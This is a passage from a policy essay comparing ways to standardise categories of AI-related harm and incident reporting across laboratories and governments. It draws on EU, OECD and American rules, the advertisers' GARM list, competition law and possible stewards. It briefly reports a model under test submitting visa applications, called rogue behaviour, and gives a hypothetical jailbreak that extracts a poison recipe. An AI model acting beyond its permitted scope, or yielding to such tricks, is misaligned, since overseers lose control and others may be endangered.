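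The laboratories could all adopt A's list, they could share a core category for race and religion and each add the rest on their own, or they could keep their lists and publish a crosswalk between them.

| Design | Hate reported by A, B and C | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list for all (A's) | 42, 42, 42 | Full comparison | B's own boundary and C's count of remarks about occupation |
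| Common core with local additions | 30 each in the core, plus 12 at A and 8 at C | Comparison of the core, and local detail | Comparison of everything outside the core |
| Separate lists and a crosswalk | 42, 30, 38 | Every company's own categories | Exact conversion |

The crosswalk is less precise than it looks. If B has 50 remarks under insults, the crosswalk shows only that some of them would count as hate at company A, so B's hate total by A's definition could be anywhere from 30 to 80. B would have to relabel all its insults to find the true figure of 42, or relabel a random sample to estimate it.

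Six companies also need 15 crosswalks to connect every pair of lists, and whenever one company revises its list, five crosswalks go out of date. If each company instead maps its list to a common core, they need only six crosswalks, and a revision to one company's list affects only one of them. But converting one company's figures into another's then takes two steps. If each step puts 90 per cent of answers in the right category, and the errors are independent, about 81 per cent are categorised correctly at both steps.

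A common core works only if each local category fits entirely inside a core category or entirely outside it. If a company had a single category for "attacks on minorities", covering both race and sexuality, nobody could tell from its figures how many attacks were about race. Some national versions of the ICD broke this rule.

The companies could avoid much of this trouble by recording who a remark demeans and leaving the word "hate" out of the shared list. The list would have separate codes for race, religion, sexuality and occupation. Each company could total the codes it considers hate, and decide separately which to block. Annotators would have to make finer distinctions and might agree less often. But B could report remarks about sexuality without changing its rules, so this version of the common core seems the best of the designs.

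### The case for waiting

Companies that share a list also share its blind spots. Suppose each of six companies has a 30 per cent chance of overlooking a new kind of harm when it writes its list. The chance that all six overlook it is about 1 in 1,400 (0.3⁶) if they work independently, but 30 per cent if they share one list. Real companies are far from independent, since they read one another's policies and hire from the same places. None of the separately written company policies in the AIR 2024 comparison mentioned harm to workers' rights and jobs. The true loss from sharing is therefore smaller than this calculation implies, but a user who found a gap in a shared definition could still exploit that gap in every product that relied on the definition.

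Another objection is that whoever writes a common list will impose their norms on everyone else. SalamahBench reclassified some regional issues and controversial historical events as harmless when it converted Arabic datasets to the MLCommons list. A list drafted mostly by American engineers would probably require many such changes elsewhere. The opposite danger is that governments would bargain their own priorities into the list. China already requires companies to test for content that harms the national image, and including that category in an international taxonomy could make it look respectable, as critics feared ICD-11 would do for traditional medicine.

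Early agreement would also discourage experiments. If the Bielik Guard team had felt obliged to use the standard list, nobody could have found out how well its own five categories for Polish worked.

Waiting also has drawbacks, because each year without a shared core adds figures that nobody can compare, and companies build more software on their own lists. The objections to agreeing now matter most for categories such as hate or political content, where people disagree about what is harmful, and much less for death, serious injury or power cuts, which nearly everyone wants to prevent and already knows how to describe. Laboratories and governments could therefore agree now on categories for the consequences of AI incidents, and take longer over categories of content.

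### What European and American rules require

The European Union has already partly standardized the risks that AI companies assess. The safety and security chapter of its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires companies that make the most capable models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They also have to look for other large-scale risks, such as those to public health and fundamental rights. The code does not list types of harmful content, so each company can decide where to draw the line between hate and insults.

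The code's incident rules classify events by outcome. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm, and runs from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Outcome | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
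| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in July 2025. But the AI Act requires the makers of these models to report serious incidents whether or not they have signed.

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, uses very similar categories. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard". *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) lists 29 items of information for a report, seven of them mandatory. The framework is already a common core to which a country could add its own questions.

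American arrangements start from what the model does. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary commitment. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and a board committee that oversees the work, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The risks listed in the accord include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. These overlap with three of the four European risks, all except harmful manipulation.

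The companies later agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed its team, hired an auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of its board committee. A White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes controls that monitor models "around critical areas", but sets no common definitions for those areas. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Each of the six companies could therefore pass its own auditor's review against a different list of areas. The signatories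 did promise to meet regularly to establish standards, and they could compare their categories at those meetings.

The government is also planning an incident reporting system that should give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force in charge of it adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120-day period ends on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' standards are due. Its first action, after a report that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, was to tell companies to report and immediately correct any such rogue behaviour (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

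The two axes pick out different events. The table below gives a likely reading of each scheme, since the American one is unfinished.

| Event | EU code | OECD | Planned American system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man with toothache takes the dose a chatbot gave him and suffers serious liver damage | Report within 15 days | Incident | Perhaps "other issues" |
| A user tricks a chatbot into giving a recipe for poison, but nobody makes it | Probably no report | Hazard | Jailbreak |
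| A model under test submits visa applications | Probably no report, unless it caused a serious breach | Hazard or incident, depending on the harm | Rogue behaviour |

An American count of jailbreaks and a European count of serious injuries could both be accurate and still include hardly any of the same events. A form that recorded both what the model did and what happened afterwards would serve both governments. It would need only two short lists, and each government could keep its own list.

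### What happened to the advertisers' list

Advertisers built something close to a common core but lost it within five years. In 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which companies used to bargain with online platforms over safety standards, according to Engadget's *Judge tosses out X's advertiser boycott lawsuit*. In 2020 GARM published a list of eleven sensitive subjects, including hate speech, terrorism and sexual content, and in 2022 it added misinformation.

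For each subject, the list described a "floor" of content that no advertisement should appear beside, followed by high, medium and low levels of risk. A toy maker could avoid all three levels while a film studio accepted some of them. The advertisers therefore shared the descriptions but made their own decisions about content above the floor.

In August 2024 Elon Musk's X sued the WFA and several advertisers. It argued that their coordinated use of GARM's standards was an illegal boycott, as The Next Web explains in *Judge throws out Musk’s advertising boycott lawsuit against X’s former sponsors*. Within days the WFA closed GARM, saying that the allegations had drained the small organisation's resources.

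The defendants won nineteen months later. Judge Jane Boyle wrote that "X has not stated an antitrust injury," according to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026) reports that losing revenue or having to cut prices was not enough, because X had to show that a violation of competition law had caused its loss. That reasoning only partly protects other groups that share standards, because a plaintiff with a clearer injury, such as a competitor shut out of a market, might do better.

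The case continues. X appealed, and in July 2026 it settled with the WFA. According to the headline of MediaPost's *WFA, X Settle GARM Suit* (2026), they also pledged not to restart GARM. In August the Justice Department backed X's attempt to revive its claims against ten advertisers, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands have asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal (Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*).

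No court has found GARM's list illegal, but no organisation maintains it now. For a small organisation, the cost of defending a lawsuit can matter more than the chance of losing. AI companies have much more money than GARM had, but a consortium such as MLCommons does not, and its members might leave if they were sued for taking part.

### What competitors may agree on

AI companies have already been sued over an alleged agreement less definite than a shared taxonomy. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver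 from competition law for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

A common list of harms is very different from an agreement to slow down, but it could draw a similar complaint. If the companies agreed that all their chatbots would refuse questions about doses, the man with toothache could say that he was paying for a worse product and had no better one to switch to. The companies might not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding by engineers, who had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

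Competition law can also apply to how companies write a standard. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited new members to a standards association to vote at its annual meeting against allowing plastic conduit in an electrical code. The Supreme Court held that they could be liable even though governments routinely adopted that code. Similarly, a few AI companies could vote to add a hazard to a shared taxonomy because their own models handle it well and a cheaper rival's does not.

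Competition law is more lenient when standards are set through open procedures. A 2004 American statute requires courts to weigh the benefits of a qualifying standards organisation's work against the harm to competition. To qualify, the organisation must have open and balanced procedures. If it has also notified the authorities, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages from it, rather than the usual triple damages. The statute does not protect the companies that take part. In Europe, the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors offer similar reassurance for a standard if anyone can join the work, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can get access to the standard on fair terms.

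Whether AI companies need more than this is disputed. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered the business group's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. They seem right about taxonomies. Companies can share descriptions and test results without agreeing on what to refuse, and guidance could fairly easily confirm that this is allowed. An exemption would be more useful for an agreement to delay a product, where the restriction itself is the purpose. According to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026), the leaders of the White House task force include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal competition authorities, so companies have an official they can ask for guidance.

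### Who could maintain the list?

A steward needs a mandate that covers the subject, money that doesn't depend on a single sponsor, procedures open to outsiders, and some way to get people to use the taxonomy. None of the candidates has all four.

| Candidate | Mandate | Main funding | Openness | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | AI benchmarks, including safety | Member companies and sponsors | Anyone can join the working group | None |
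| ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies | Standards for most industries | National members and sales of standards | National bodies send experts and vote | Only where a law or contract cites a standard |
| Frontier Model Forum | Safety of the most capable models | Member companies | Members only | Only what members agree among themselves |
| OECD | Policy and statistics for its members | Governments | Governments decide, with advice from experts | Can bind member governments that do not abstain, but not companies directly |
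| Individual governments | Whatever their laws allow | Taxes | Varies | Strong, but only within their own territory |

MLCommons is the best candidate for content categories, because it already has a list of hazards and a test that uses it, and other teams have adopted parts of the list. But it is not fully independent, because companies whose chatbots it grades help fund it and choose the hazards. It could reduce their influence by capping each company's share of its budget and reserving seats for doctors, consumer groups and researchers from outside the industry. Replacing company money with a single grant would make MLCommons depend on one funder, which the scare over CVE's contract showed is also risky.

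ISO and IEC have the most experience with international agreement, and they run a joint committee on AI. Each country has one vote, which gives Singapore as much formal influence as the United States. But a new standard typically takes about three years, and each standard is normally reviewed every five years. MLCommons went from a draft of its list to a full version in less than a year. The standards bodies would be better suited to standardizing the method than the list, including how to number categories, record versions and publish comparability ratios, because a good method should change much less often. Their standards also usually cost money, which would be a nuisance for small developers.

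Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum can probably act fastest, since few people need to agree and they know their own systems. It is the riskiest choice under competition law, because a closed group of leading rivals would decide which harms count. It could supply reports of new harms to a more open steward.

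The OECD is the natural organization to maintain incident categories. It has published definitions that are close to Europe's, and the United States is a member. China isn't, which limits how global the framework could become. OECD decisions bind every member that does not abstain, but members have to agree on them, whereas WHO's assembly can adopt regulations by vote. Either kind of rule depends on countries staying members, and the United States has left WHO.

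Governments are the only candidates that can compel companies to use a list, as China does, but they can change terms unpredictably. On the day of the Accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order left legal definitions unchanged, so officials now use a different name from the one in the law. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies still said "AI" more than two months later. Changing a name this way mostly causes confusion, but redrawing a category this way could make earlier and later figures impossible to compare in every data series that used it.

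It would therefore be best to divide the work. MLCommons could maintain the content categories, the OECD could maintain the incident categories, and governments could decide which companies have to report. The two organizations could make inconsistent changes, but their lists classify different things, and a report can include a code from each.

The remaining difficulty is how a law should refer to a list that someone else maintains. If the law names a particular version, companies will have to keep using it until the government changes the rule, as American hospitals did with ICD-9-CM. If it names whatever version is current, a consortium partly run by the regulated companies can change their legal duties at any time. A regulator could instead publish each new version for comment and let it take effect after, say, six months unless the regulator objects. WHO's 1948 regulations gave governments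 a similar chance to object.
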